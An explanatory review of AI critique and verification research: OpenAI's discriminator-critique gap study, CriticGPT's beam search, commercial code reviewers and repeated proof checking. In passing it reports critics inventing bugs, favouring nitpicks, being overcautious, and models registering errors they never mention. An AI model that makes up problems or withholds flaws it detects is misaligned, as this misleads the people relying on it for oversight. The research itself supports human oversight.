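When a person made the final judgement, C₈ beat C, and C_h8, the full set of eight critiques, beat both but still seemed to fall short of the discriminator. No model filters the critiques in C_h8, so poor selection by the helpfulness score can't explain that shortfall. Either the decisive flaw was often missing from the eight critiques, or people underrated it when they saw it.

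None of these comparisons isolates the effect of greedy decoding. The summary critiques were sampled at the same random nonzero temperature as the answer, so C stands for an ordinary sample. On the synthetic tasks, the critiques were sampled at temperature 0, but the researchers did not compare them with sets of eight.

The results without a person's ratings were less clear. The model's score for a single critique (C_m) did about as well as a person's rating of it, but taking the best of eight (C_m8) did not clearly improve on this, except perhaps for the large models. This method depends on helpfulness scores being comparable between answers, and the study's printed samples suggest that they are not. Across the ten answers, the critique with the highest helpfulness score (0.948) was that the summary of Noël Oakeshott's family left out her children's names. The summary's critiqueability score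 was only 0.480, the sixth highest. The labeller agreed that the names were missing, but the ten answers contain worse flaws.

Saunders and colleagues also tried choosing among more than two answers, with a person rating one critique of each. Choosing from four worked better than from two, but choosing from eight may have worked worse than from four. The data are noisy, though over-optimisation would produce this pattern.

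### Honest and misleading answers

The researchers then tested whether the model's critiques could replace direct judgements of answers in training. They had in mind a simple two-step debate, in which a model answers a question, a critic attacks the answer, and a person accepts the answer only if the critique is unhelpful. In the test, they used the helpfulness score instead of a person.

The comparison used the pairs of honest and deliberately misleading summaries from the assistance experiment. In the first method, the largest model wrote n critiques of each answer at temperature 0.5, and the highest helpfulness score among them counted as the evidence against that answer. The method then picked the answer with less evidence against it. The second method used no critiques and picked the answer with the lower critiqueability score.

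Accuracy rose with n but levelled off below the accuracy of the critiqueability score. Saunders and colleagues concluded that naive two-step debate would work less well on this task than training directly on people's judgements of the answers.

One pair of answers from the assistance experiment shows how the method could choose a misleading answer over an honest one. In the story, soldiers take away the father of a girl called Yafa. The honest answer says so, but the misleading answer says they took her mother. One critique of the misleading answer corrects this error and has a helpfulness score of 0.74. A critique of the honest answer says it should mention Yafa running upstairs for her father's gloves, and this critique scores 0.77. If these were the highest scores on each side, the method would choose the misleading answer. Sampling more critiques might not correct the mistake, because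 nearly every short summary leaves out some detail that a critic can ask for.

This supports the researchers' suspicion that the helpfulness score favours nitpicks. But the severity model they proposed would need reliable labels, and the Yafa example also raises doubts about those. The labeller who adopted the correction marked the error as critical but still gave the answer 7 out of 7.

Noise of this kind may also make discrimination look better than it would on harder tasks. Careless labelling mistakes average out over a large training set, so the discriminator can become more accurate than the people who labelled its data. But if the labellers all miss the same kind of flaw, the discriminator learns to miss it too. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered yet. Human labels can't teach a discriminator to recognise it, but a critic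 might describe it in a way that people could then verify. Critiques are therefore worth improving even where discrimination currently works better.

### Why the critiques might fall short

Some flaws that a model detects may be impossible to put into words. People can tell a cat from a dog, but find it hard to explain why a particular photo shows a cat and not a dog. A model may likewise judge a summary by many weak signs, none of which would make a sensible critique. Saunders and colleagues list this as a limitation of their overall approach. Sampling more critiques would not help, because none of them could state the reason for the model's judgment.

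It is also possible that the model could state the flaw but never learned to. OpenAI trained it to imitate critiques written by labellers and did not use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, so no critique was rewarded for naming the flaw behind a high critiqueability score. OpenAI did use reinforcement learning for the later bug-finding critic in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), but the choice of reward matters. *Critique-RL* (2025) tested rewards based on the answers that another model wrote after reading the critiques. One such reward made the critic too cautious, and it encouraged the other model to leave answers alone. Another made the critic too aggressive, so it helped to fix wrong answers but risked spoiling right ones. The paper suggests that both rewards failed because they targeted the critic's helpfulness and not its ability to tell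 right answers from wrong ones.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence that models can register an error without mentioning it. The researchers planted mistakes in models' chains of thought, and the models often recovered and reached the correct answer without writing that anything had been wrong. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity linked to this silent recovery, and could control error detection by strengthening or weakening the pattern. However, the models were writing their own reasoning, not responding to a request for a critique, and might have named the mistake if asked.

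The weak selector explains the debate test well, where a nitpick can outscore a serious error. It explains less of the main result, because C uses a single critique with no selector.

The remaining possibility is that the discriminator predicts the label without detecting flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognise the writing style of particular labellers and associate some of those styles with weaker summaries. Leike argues that a trained discriminator is a good test of what information a model has, because training should find any simple pattern in the model's internal activity that predicts the label. But training would find a pattern in writing style just as easily, and there would then be no hidden flaw for a critique to report.

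Style can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was also positive for 3-SAT, which involves no labellers. In the debate test, the same person wrote the honest and the misleading answer in each pair, so recognising the author would not have helped, although deliberate deception might leave its own cues. Nobody has measured how much the discriminator relied on such cues in the model-written summaries, so the gap there is best read as an upper limit on the flaws the model detected but left out of its critiques, at least if people judged the critiques correctly.

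### Verdicts and reasons in newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 still find models that correctly reject an answer but give the wrong reason or no adequate reason. Stronger models seem to do this less. None of these studies repeats OpenAI's comparison. They check whether the reason for a verdict is right, which is a different measure because a model that gives a wrong reason may have guessed the verdict.

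This type of test responds to a weakness in earlier benchmarks. *RealCritic* (2025) criticises the CriticBench benchmark for treating every critique with a correct verdict as a good one. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) scores model judges by their stated reasons, arguing that a judge can easily flag a flaw for the wrong reason. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) examines the same failure in models that look for security vulnerabilities in code.

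In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) measured how often judges detected an error and how often they located it. They took 450 mathematical solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, and replaced one step near the middle with a plausible but illogical version. They then asked three models from 2025 to give the number of the first faulty step or report that there was none. OpenAI's o4-mini flagged an error in 94% of the altered solutions and named the right step in 68%. DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged an error in 88% and named the right step in 56%.

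These figures exaggerate the gap because the judges also flagged errors where none existed. Among the original solutions, o4-mini flagged 40% and DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged 49%. If false alarms are equally common in the altered solutions and unrelated to the planted error, o4-mini detected about 90% of the planted errors and DeepSeek-V3.1 about 77%. Each rate is still more than 20 percentage points above the share of errors that the model located. But a judge that wrongly flagged an earlier step would have reported that step and been marked wrong, even if it had also detected the planted error. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from false alarms rather than an inability to locate real errors.

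Naming a step is also easier than explaining what is wrong with it. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judge models, none released after 2025. Each chose between a good answer and one with a planted error, and gave a brief reason. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not one of the seven, then decided whether the reason identified the relevant error. On 245 hard items, the share of correct verdicts that came with a sound reason ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

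The ranking of the judges is unreliable. The 95% interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash runs from 11% to 78%, and Li and colleagues advise treating these results as a qualitative signal. In their comparison with a human annotator, the evaluator never accepted a reason the human had rejected, but it rejected some the human had accepted, mostly reasons about omissions, so the true shares are probably somewhat higher. The measure can also make a poor judge look better than it is, because it leaves out the items the judge got wrong. GPT-4o-mini gave a sound reason for 75% of its correct verdicts, but got both the verdict and the reason right on only about 20% of all items, compared with 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

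*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) shows the difference between weak and strong models more clearly. Reviewers read the reasoning behind the judges' verdicts and described 30–75% of a weak Qwen judge's correct rejections as "lucky", because the judge had not done the work that would justify them. In a stronger pairing of Qwen3.5 models, the judge worked out or checked the answer for itself in nearly every correct verdict. The lucky rejections suggest that the weak judge had little hidden knowledge to explain, even though they look like the discriminator-critique gap.

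Strict judges can also hide the problem. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting rejected 95 valid mathematical proofs, nearly always because it was too strict, and accepted 112 invalid ones. A judge this strict will presumably also reject some invalid proofs over a trivial point while missing the real error, and these rejections would still count as correct verdicts.

Models still fail to use what they can detect. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had models write proofs in a simple formal language that a program can check. The models often made invalid inferences in their proofs that they rejected when they saw the same inferences on their own. Hidden knowledge is easier to establish here than in the summary experiments, because the researchers could test a model on the same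 step it got wrong. But the test shows a gap between writing proofs and judging individual steps, and a model that rejects an inference may still explain the error badly.

Errors of omission are especially hard to detect and explain. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) asked six models that can read images, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether a chain of reasoning contained an error and, if so, what type. All six did worst on omissions, probably because a missing step, unlike a contradiction or an invented fact, leaves nothing in the text to point to. They also detected omissions inconsistently from one sample to the next. Drawing several critiques could help here, since one may report a missing step that another overlooks, but the selector would then have to recognise that the step is missing and that the answer needs it.

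## Code: CriticGPT's search for critiques that find bugs without inventing them

The critic in OpenAI's 2022 summary experiments learned only by imitating people, and the score that ranked its critiques tended to favour trivial ones. In June 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI addressed both problems in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* with CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 family that reads a programming question and ChatGPT's answer, then comments on parts of the code. They also built a search over critiques with an explicit setting for how many doubtful claims to tolerate in order to catch more bugs. Current models program far better than GPT-4 did, so the results are dated, but later code reviewers have had to make the same trade-off.

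Each comment in a CriticGPT critique follows a quotation from the code, which the researchers call a highlight. One task asked for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT quoted that line and objected that files in a similarly named directory would pass the check. The objection is correct because "/safedir_old" also begins with "/safedir". CriticGPT then criticised the code for opening files only for reading, although the task had not asked for anything else, and warned that printing an error message might reveal internal details. The researchers concluded that CriticGPT caught a security vulnerability but overstated the other issues.

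### Training on planted bugs

For most of the training data, a contractor edited a subtle bug into a program written by ChatGPT, then described the bug as if reporting it in a code review. OpenAI also gave contractors a critic model and asked them to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three samples. OpenAI did not enforce this strictly, but the check made the bugs noticeably harder to find. Many of them were probably bugs that a critic catches on some attempts and misses on others, and sampling several critiques helps most with bugs of this kind.

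The contractor then rated four critiques of the altered program side by side, three written by models and one the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor used seven-point scales to record whether each critique included the planted bug, missed any severe problem, or contained a nitpick or made-up problem, and how good it was overall. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings. Reinforcement learning then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

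Planting bugs helps because the rater knows at least one bug that a good critique must mention. When the code came straight from ChatGPT's training data, raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. They agreed more when the code contained a planted bug, and most of all on whether a critique mentioned that bug. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, though only GPT-4, in place of human raters, evaluated them. The researchers suspect that inconsistent ratings produced a worse reward model.

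The researchers tested CriticGPT on two sets of programs because the bugs people plant differ from the ones models produce by accident. One set contained planted bugs kept out of training, and the other contained ChatGPT's mistakes, in programs where a human rater had already pointed out a clear fault. ChatGPT's mistakes were less severe on average than the planted bugs and easier for people to find.

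### Force Sampling Beam Search

Reinforcement learning made the critic more precise but also more cautious. Its claims were more often true, but on the natural bugs it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT with a suitable prompt. (The researchers think this was partly because ChatGPT had received more training overall.) Plain best-of-n would not fully solve the problem, since a pool drawn from a cautious critic consists mostly of short critiques. Force Sampling Beam Search, which Maja Trębacz devised for the project, makes the critic continue past the point where it would have stopped:

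1. Start the critique with the marks that open a quotation, so that the critic has to quote some part of the code and comment on it. Sample four continuations.
2. Score the four critiques with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Reopen both. Delete the token that ended the critique, delete the last paragraph if it has no highlight, and add the opening marks again. Sample four continuations of each, score the eight results and keep the best two.
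4. Repeat the previous step until there have been four rounds in total.
5. Rank the critiques from all the rounds together and return the one with the highest value of

reward score + length modifier × number of highlights

The first round starts from one point and produces four critiques. Each of the three later rounds starts from two critiques and produces eight. With n continuations, k survivors and d rounds, the number of critiques in the final ranking is

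n × [k × (d − 1) + 1] = 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28

The reward model rates finished critiques and the search then reopens the best of them, whereas most step-by-step searches have to score unfinished text. The disadvantage is that the 28 critiques are not independent. All those written after the first round derive from the same two critiques, so if the reward model overrates a false comment in one of them, that comment can appear in much of the pool.

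Forcing another highlight can also lead the critic to invent bugs. A critic that has already reported every bug it can find must still quote some code, and will probably criticize it. The reward model should then score the longer critique lower, and the length modifier determines how large a drop is acceptable.

Suppose the search ends with two leading candidates. The short critique has two highlights and a reward score of 1.2, and the long one has four highlights and a score of 0.9.

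| Critique | Highlights | Reward score | Total at modifier 0.1 | Total at modifier 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Long | 4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The search picks the short critique when the modifier is 0.1 and the long one when it is 0.2. The two extra highlights lower the reward score by 0.3, or 0.15 each, so the long critique wins whenever the modifier is above 0.15. The modifier is the drop in reward score that the user will accept for one more comment. The bonus is the same for a real bug, a nitpick and an invented bug, so only the reward score distinguishes between them.

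The researchers tried four values of the modifier, chosen to match the 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the lengths they had sampled. With the trained critic, these averaged about two, three, four and five highlights per critique. In the paper, "CriticGPT" without further detail means the trained critic with search at the 50th percentile.

### Comprehensive critiques and invented bugs

In human ratings on the natural bugs, modifier settings that gave more comprehensive critiques also gave more nitpicks and invented problems. The modifier lets a user adjust this trade-off without retraining the critic, but McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of human ratings and train a separate model for each setting, which was too expensive.

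The same search worked less well with ChatGPT as the critic. The reward model picked out more comprehensive critiques, but they were never as precise as CriticGPT's. ChatGPT wrote longer critiques to begin with, averaging four to seven highlights at the same four percentiles. A likely reason for the weaker result is that nearly every long critique in the pool included a made-up bug, which left few accurate long ones to select, whatever the modifier.

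In one condition, contractors received CriticGPT's critique as a draft to edit. They often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's but contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs, a combination no search setting achieved. Contractors working alone invented the fewest problems but missed much more.

This filtering relied on contractors who reported a median of five years' experience with Python. Those writing critiques spent a median of about fifty minutes on each. Even so, OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement of CriticGPT, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), that contractors sometimes labelled an answer wrongly after seeing an invented bug. McAleese and colleagues add that their method lowers the rate of nitpicks and invented bugs, but that the rate remains "quite high".

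### Two results of 63%

On the natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human contractors in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. Both figures round to 63%, but the paper's abstract reports the comparison with contractors, while the announcement reports the one with ChatGPT. Critiques that contractors had edited from CriticGPT's drafts beat those of unassisted contractors in 60.4% of comparisons. This is no better than CriticGPT's result alone, so removing invented bugs did not visibly raise the overall ratings. On the planted bugs, which resemble the training data, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

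All the CriticGPT results in that paragraph combine a specially trained critic with a search over 28 critiques, so they cannot show how much selection contributed, though some narrower comparisons help.

The effect of training is clearest where the critic wrote a single critique without search. On planted bugs, raters still clearly preferred its critiques to ChatGPT's, and it missed fewer of the bugs. By a rough extrapolation, a model without the special training would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training computation to match it. On natural bugs, the critic had higher precision and recall than a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training, so its advantage was not limited to planted bugs.

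Compared with the same critic without search, search generally increased both the share of planted bugs that the critic mentioned and the comprehensiveness of its critiques of natural bugs. The search uses the same reward model that had shaped the critic's training, so it could have found critiques that scored well only with that model. Human raters also saw an improvement, which is reassuring about over-optimisation. It seems that training supplied most of the precision, and search then recovered bugs that the cautious critic would have left out.

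The researchers did not report results for the simplest alternative, which is to sample 28 independent critiques and rank them by the same formula. It is therefore unclear whether forcing highlights and pruning in rounds works better than plain best-of-28 with a bonus for length. The researchers also did not compare the search with a single greedy critique.

### What one critique could and could not catch

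The researchers also ran the critic without search on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When its single sampled critique reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. This comparison makes the critic look somewhat better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers it had criticized, which were presumably worse than average.

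When people started with the answers whose critiques the reward model scored highest, they came across more real problems and fewer invented ones. A selector can therefore be used to choose which answers people review, as well as which critique of an answer they see.

The results on harder programs were mostly negative. Contractors had twenty minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competition problem passed its tests, without running either, and critiques did not help them significantly. The researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times to get correct solutions to such hard problems, but they sampled only one critique of each solution, from an early critic without search. They suspect this imbalance caused the failure. Spending more computation on the critic might have corrected it, but they did not study this in any depth.

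To study whether models report the flaws they detect, Saunders and colleagues had treated a discriminator's verdicts as a measure of what the critic could have said. McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators to recognise code with planted bugs. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A discriminator can therefore miss flaws that a critic can name, so its verdicts don't fully measure what a model knows. The researchers tentatively reached the same conclusion and left the discriminator-critique gap to future work.

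### From a research critic to deployed reviewers

CriticGPT reviewed short, self-contained programs. But programmers mostly work on large shared codebases, where they submit each change as a pull request for colleagues to check before merging it. Since 2025, several companies have sold automated reviewers that comment on pull requests, and their developers have described how these tools generate and filter comments.

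Trębacz later helped build the reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes CriticGPT as an influence on the team's methods but unsuitable for practical use. Most earlier reviewers saw only the lines that a pull request changed. The Codex reviewer can also search the rest of the codebase and run code, so it can check a suspected bug before reporting it. In OpenAI's evaluations, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms with this access than without it, and special training improved the results further.

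OpenAI chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a noisy reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues express the aim as a value to maximise:

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

The C terms stand for what a finding saves if it is right, what it takes to check, and the damage it does if it is wrong. Suppose an unreported bug wastes an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes ten more. A comment with a 50% chance of being right is worth 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes. At a 20% chance it is worth 12 − 5 − 8 = −1 minute, so the reviewer should leave it out. A typo correction that saves four minutes isn't worth making even if it is certainly right, because it takes five minutes to check. This rule is stricter than CriticGPT's length modifier, which gives every extra highlight the same bonus however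 minor the bug.

Users can write instructions that set how much the reviewer reports, from only the most critical problems to as many findings as possible. Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer with different amounts of computation. A small amount was enough to find a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed, and more computation mainly reduced false alarms. The test could not credit the reviewer for finding new bugs, so it may have understated what the extra computation found.

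OpenAI makes the opposite choice when it uses automated checks to train code-writing models. It accepts over-sensitive checks because catching as many mistakes as possible matters more and no programmer has to read the false alarms. McAleese and colleagues left open which balance is best for training, and this choice is a practical answer, though OpenAI presents it as a design decision, not the result of the expensive experiment they had described.

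### Filtering by agreement and by verification

Cursor, which makes a code editor, used a more direct form of sampling and selection when it launched its reviewer, Bugbot, in July 2025. According to *Building a better Bugbot* (Kaplan, 2026), the system examined each pull request eight times in parallel. It shuffled the order of the changes each time, which varied the model's reasoning without raising the temperature. It then grouped similar findings, discarded any that came up in only one pass, and merged each remaining group into one description. Finally, a separate model looked for false positives.

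Kaplan calls the third of these operations majority voting, but his rule keeps any finding that appears in at least two of eight passes. That is a sensible compromise for bugs, which are easy to miss. It still discards a real bug found in only one pass, and it keeps a false alarm if the model tends to misread the code the same way each time. The separate check for false positives is needed to catch those repeated false alarms.

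Later in 2025, Cursor replaced the fixed sequence of passes, the best-documented example of selection in a commercial reviewer, with an agent that decides where to look and which tools to use. Kaplan says this brought the largest gains. The agent was at first too cautious, as CriticGPT had been without search, so Cursor prompted it to investigate every suspicious pattern. Across 40 major experiments, the share of reported bugs that programmers fixed before merging rose from 52% to over 70%, and the average number of bugs reported per review rose from 0.4 to 0.7. Kaplan doesn't give separate figures for the eight passes, the vote or the agent.

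Anthropic introduced a code reviewer that relies more on verification than on agreement among agents. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a team of agents that look for bugs in parallel, try to confirm them, and rank them by severity. According to the product's documentation, *Code Review*, each agent looks for a different class of problem, and a further step checks the candidates against how the code behaves. Because the agents look for different things, a finding from only one of them isn't suspect, and agreement would be a poor filter.

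Anthropic's reviewer uses severity labels to separate bugs that should block a merge from minor "nits". The labels address the weakness of OpenAI's 2022 helpfulness score, which could rank a nitpick above a serious error. Users can limit the number of nits in a review, or require claims about the code's behaviour to cite a file and line. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25. InfoQ (2026) reported that some developers doubted whether this would be practical for teams with many pull requests.

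*SWR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark built from real code changes, tests repeated review more directly. It collects several reviews of the same change, either from one model or from several different ones, then uses another model call to merge them into one report. Merging consistently raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, but recall improved more than precision, and the paper still names false positives as a priority. This result fits the commercial designs, which generate findings and then remove bad ones in a separate step.

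### How accurate are the deployed reviewers?

The developers report encouraging figures about their own products. Trębacz and colleagues say that authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the Codex reviewer's comments, and that over 80% of reactions to comments were positive. Comments led to a change 46% of the time on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% on those written by people. Anthropic says that its engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, and that the share of its pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%.

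None of these figures strictly measures precision, because nobody established whether each reported bug was real. They also vary considerably with the method and with who does the measuring. *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, written by Zhao for Cursor, compares Bugbot with its competitors by using a language model to judge whether the code's author had dealt with each comment by the time of the merge. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, an academic study by Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), counts how often someone had marked the discussion of a comment as resolved, across 54,713 comments on 341 popular Python projects.

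| Reviewer | Developer's own figure | Cursor's comparison | Cynthia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Bugbot | over 70% | 78% | 67% |
| OpenAI Codex | 53% | 45% | 55% |
| GitHub Copilot | none given | 47% | 73% |

The table is not a sound basis for ranking the reviewers. Copilot is more than 30 points behind Bugbot in Cursor's comparison but ahead of it in the academic study, and both measures have faults. Cursor is ranking its own product, and its judge may make mistakes. The academic count depends on a button that people can press without changing any code, or forget to press after fixing the bug. The reviewers also comment on different things. About 88% of the resolved comments from Codex and Cursor concerned functional defects, compared with 18% of Copilot's. Many of Copilot's were about documentation or alternative approaches.

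Some unresolved comments are right, although Zhao treats them as false positives. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments in which the pull request's author had replied. In about 24%, the author had accepted the comment, and in many of these had already fixed the code. Only about 14% of the comments were plainly incorrect.

The same data show why Anthropic's figure of less than 1% is hard to interpret. Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments received any reply. If Anthropic's engineers also tend to ignore bad comments without marking them, the true share of incorrect findings could be several times higher. They may be more diligent than volunteers on public projects, but Anthropic does not say how many findings they rated.

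Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, a study of pull requests written by AI agents. Developers merged 45% of those that only automated reviewers had commented on, and 68% of those that only people had commented on. In 60% of the 98 abandoned pull requests examined from the first group, at most 30% of the comments raised a significant matter such as a crash, a security hole or a performance problem. The study classified comments by keyword, which can miss useful ones. It also did not calculate the same share for merged pull requests, so it cannot show that poor comments led to the abandonment. People may not comment on changes they don't intend to merge.

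The most common objection in Cynthia and colleagues' sample, at about 24%, was that the code was meant to work that way. One reviewer complained that an alert disappeared late, and the author replied that this was the desired behaviour. Generating more reviews would not help much here, since each one would lack the same information about what the author wanted. A vote among them might only make the mistaken finding look more certain. Anthropic and Cursor both let teams supply some of that information as written rules. Cursor's reviewer also drafts its own rules from the replies and downvotes its comments receive.

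## Checking a proof many times: one objection or a majority vote

Cursor kept any bug found in at least two of eight passes. A majority vote would have required five passes to find it, and the any-objection rule would have required only one. Researchers have compared such rules most carefully on mathematical proofs, where one wrong step can invalidate the whole argument.

Voting works well for final answers because correct samples agree on the same number, while wrong ones tend to scatter. It works less well for checking proofs, because one check can find a real error that most checks miss. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, discuss a flawed solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The solution shows that a set S can't contain both a number and its negative, but later treats this as if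 all the nonzero numbers in S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. If seven of eight checks miss this error and approve the proof, a majority vote would accept it, even though the one objection is correct.

A lone objection may also be invented, though, so the choice of rule depends on both error rates.

### What eight checks do to the error rates

Let p be the chance that a single check rejects a flawed proof, and q the chance that it rejects a correct one. Under the any-objection rule, a flawed proof gets through only if all n checks miss the flaw. If the checks are independent, this has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the same reasoning applies to false alarms:

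P(reject | flawed) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

P(reject | correct) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A rule that requires at least k objections rejects a flawed proof with probability

Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j checks out of n. For a majority of eight, k is 5.

Suppose a model notices a flaw 30% of the time and rejects 5% of correct proofs. With eight checks, the any-objection rule rejects 94% of flawed proofs, but also 34% of correct ones. A majority vote almost never rejects a correct proof, but it rejects only about 6% of flawed ones, far fewer than a single check does, because at least five of the eight checks must notice a flaw that each one usually misses.

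In practice, a model that has missed a flaw once is more likely to miss it again. The average of 30% might mean that it detects half of all flaws 60% of the time and never detects the other half. Eight checks then find nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so detection cannot exceed 50%. False alarms can also be concentrated in a few proofs. If they all come from a tenth of correct proofs, each of which the model rejects half the time, eight checks reject about 10% of correct proofs, instead of the 34% expected if the checks were independent.

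| Rule | Flawed proofs rejected, independent errors | Correct proofs rejected, independent errors | Flawed proofs rejected, uneven errors | Correct proofs rejected, uneven errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 30% | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| At least one objection in eight | 94% | 34% | 50% | 10% |
| At least two in eight | 74% | 6% | 50% | 10% |
| At least five in eight | 6% | almost 0% | 30% | 4% |

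Requiring two objections looks like an excellent compromise when errors are independent. When errors are uneven, however, requiring two objections instead of one makes almost no difference, and a majority vote finds exactly as many flaws as a single check.

### Three ways to look for one error

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions*, tested the any-objection rule under the name "pessimistic verification". They tried three versions:

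- Simple: the model checks the whole proof several times, and one reported error is enough to reject it.
- Vertical: the software cuts the proof into chunks of a fixed number of lines. The model checks each chunk separately, with the whole proof in view.
- Progressive: the model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops if it finds an error. With n rounds this takes at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … = 2ⁿ − 1 checks.

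The progressive version saves the most on badly flawed proofs, which tend to fail early, while a correct proof has to pass every check. In all three versions, the prompt tells the model to accept minor, easily fixed errors and to describe the most harmful error if it rejects the proof.

The main tests used two existing benchmarks. IMO-GradingBench contains 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems, graded by people on a scale from 0 to 7. Huang and colleagues used 300 of them and counted only full marks as correct. Hard2Verify contains 200 solutions that strong models wrote to 80 competition problems, with a human label for every step. The researchers also built a benchmark of university-level problems, QiuZhen-Bench, but it isn't an independent test of their method because they used GPT-5 with progressive verification to label the solutions.

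They scored each method by balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of correct proofs accepted (TPR) and the share of flawed proofs rejected (TNR):

balanced F1 = 2 · TPR · TNR / (TPR + TNR)

As the number of checks grew, simple pessimistic verification improved steadily, while majority voting barely changed. Huang and colleagues suggest that often only a few checks find the critical mistake, so the majority vote misses it. If the checks were independent, though, adding more of them should have made detection by majority vote worse. The nearly flat result fits better with a model that finds some flaws on most attempts and others on hardly any.

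Voting gives a small improvement in some settings. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave models a reference solution and a marking scheme and had them grade 48 olympiad solutions with planted errors. They measured agreement with human grades by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Taking the most common of 16 grades instead of a single grade improved agreement by about 5% on average. The temperature was 0.1, so the 16 attempts were probably very similar. Voting did not reduce the models' leniency. Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.35 points too many on average with one attempt and 1.38 with a vote over 16.

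The same study tried best-of-16 with each of four reward models. Average agreement across the four graders in this comparison was 0.39 for a single grading, 0.42 for the vote, and between 0.36 and 0.38 for the reward models. Selecting with a general-purpose reward model was therefore slightly worse than grading once. MABGrader, a method designed for the task, reached 0.55. It has the model argue for each possible grade and then repeatedly score how fair those arguments are, with more attempts going to the promising grades. But it needs the reference solution, which doesn't exist for a new theorem.

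The main result for the any-objection rule comes from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on the 300 graded proofs. Three rounds of progressive verification raised its balanced F1 from 0.780 to 0.849, while its acceptance of correct proofs fell from 0.923 to 0.857. These figures imply that the share of flawed proofs it rejected rose from about 68% to 84%. Seven independent checks with the single check's error rates would have rejected nearly every flawed proof and 43% of the correct ones, but the real system rejected only 14% of the correct ones. The comparison is loose because checks of half or a quarter of a proof have different error rates, but it suggests that repeated checks are far from independent.

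Every check ran at temperature 1.0, so the baseline is one randomly sampled check. As in the summary and code experiments, nobody tested a single greedy check for comparison.

### Are the extra rejections mistakes?

The fall in acceptance may overstate the harm, because some of the proofs labelled correct were wrong. Huang and colleagues reread proofs that the benchmark labelled correct but a model had rejected. Gemini 3 Pro had named a critical error that the annotators missed in 8 of 10 rejections. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, had raised a nonsensical objection in 18 of 20. The any-objection rule amplifies the checker's tendencies, so it can make a strong model more accurate than the benchmark's labels and a weak model unreliable.

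The samples are small, and many of the disputes are about strictness rather than fact. In the paper's first version, a similar review of 20 GPT-5 rejections found that nine identified critical errors, nine identified minor errors and two were nonsense. The minor errors might matter to a journal referee but not to a teacher marking homework.

The review also left out the rejections that counted as successes, and some of these may rest on invented errors. More checks make this more likely. If each check has a 5% chance of inventing an error in a flawed proof, the same as in a correct one, eight independent checks produce at least one invented error in 34% of flawed proofs. The rule can therefore improve the verdicts while making the explanations worse.

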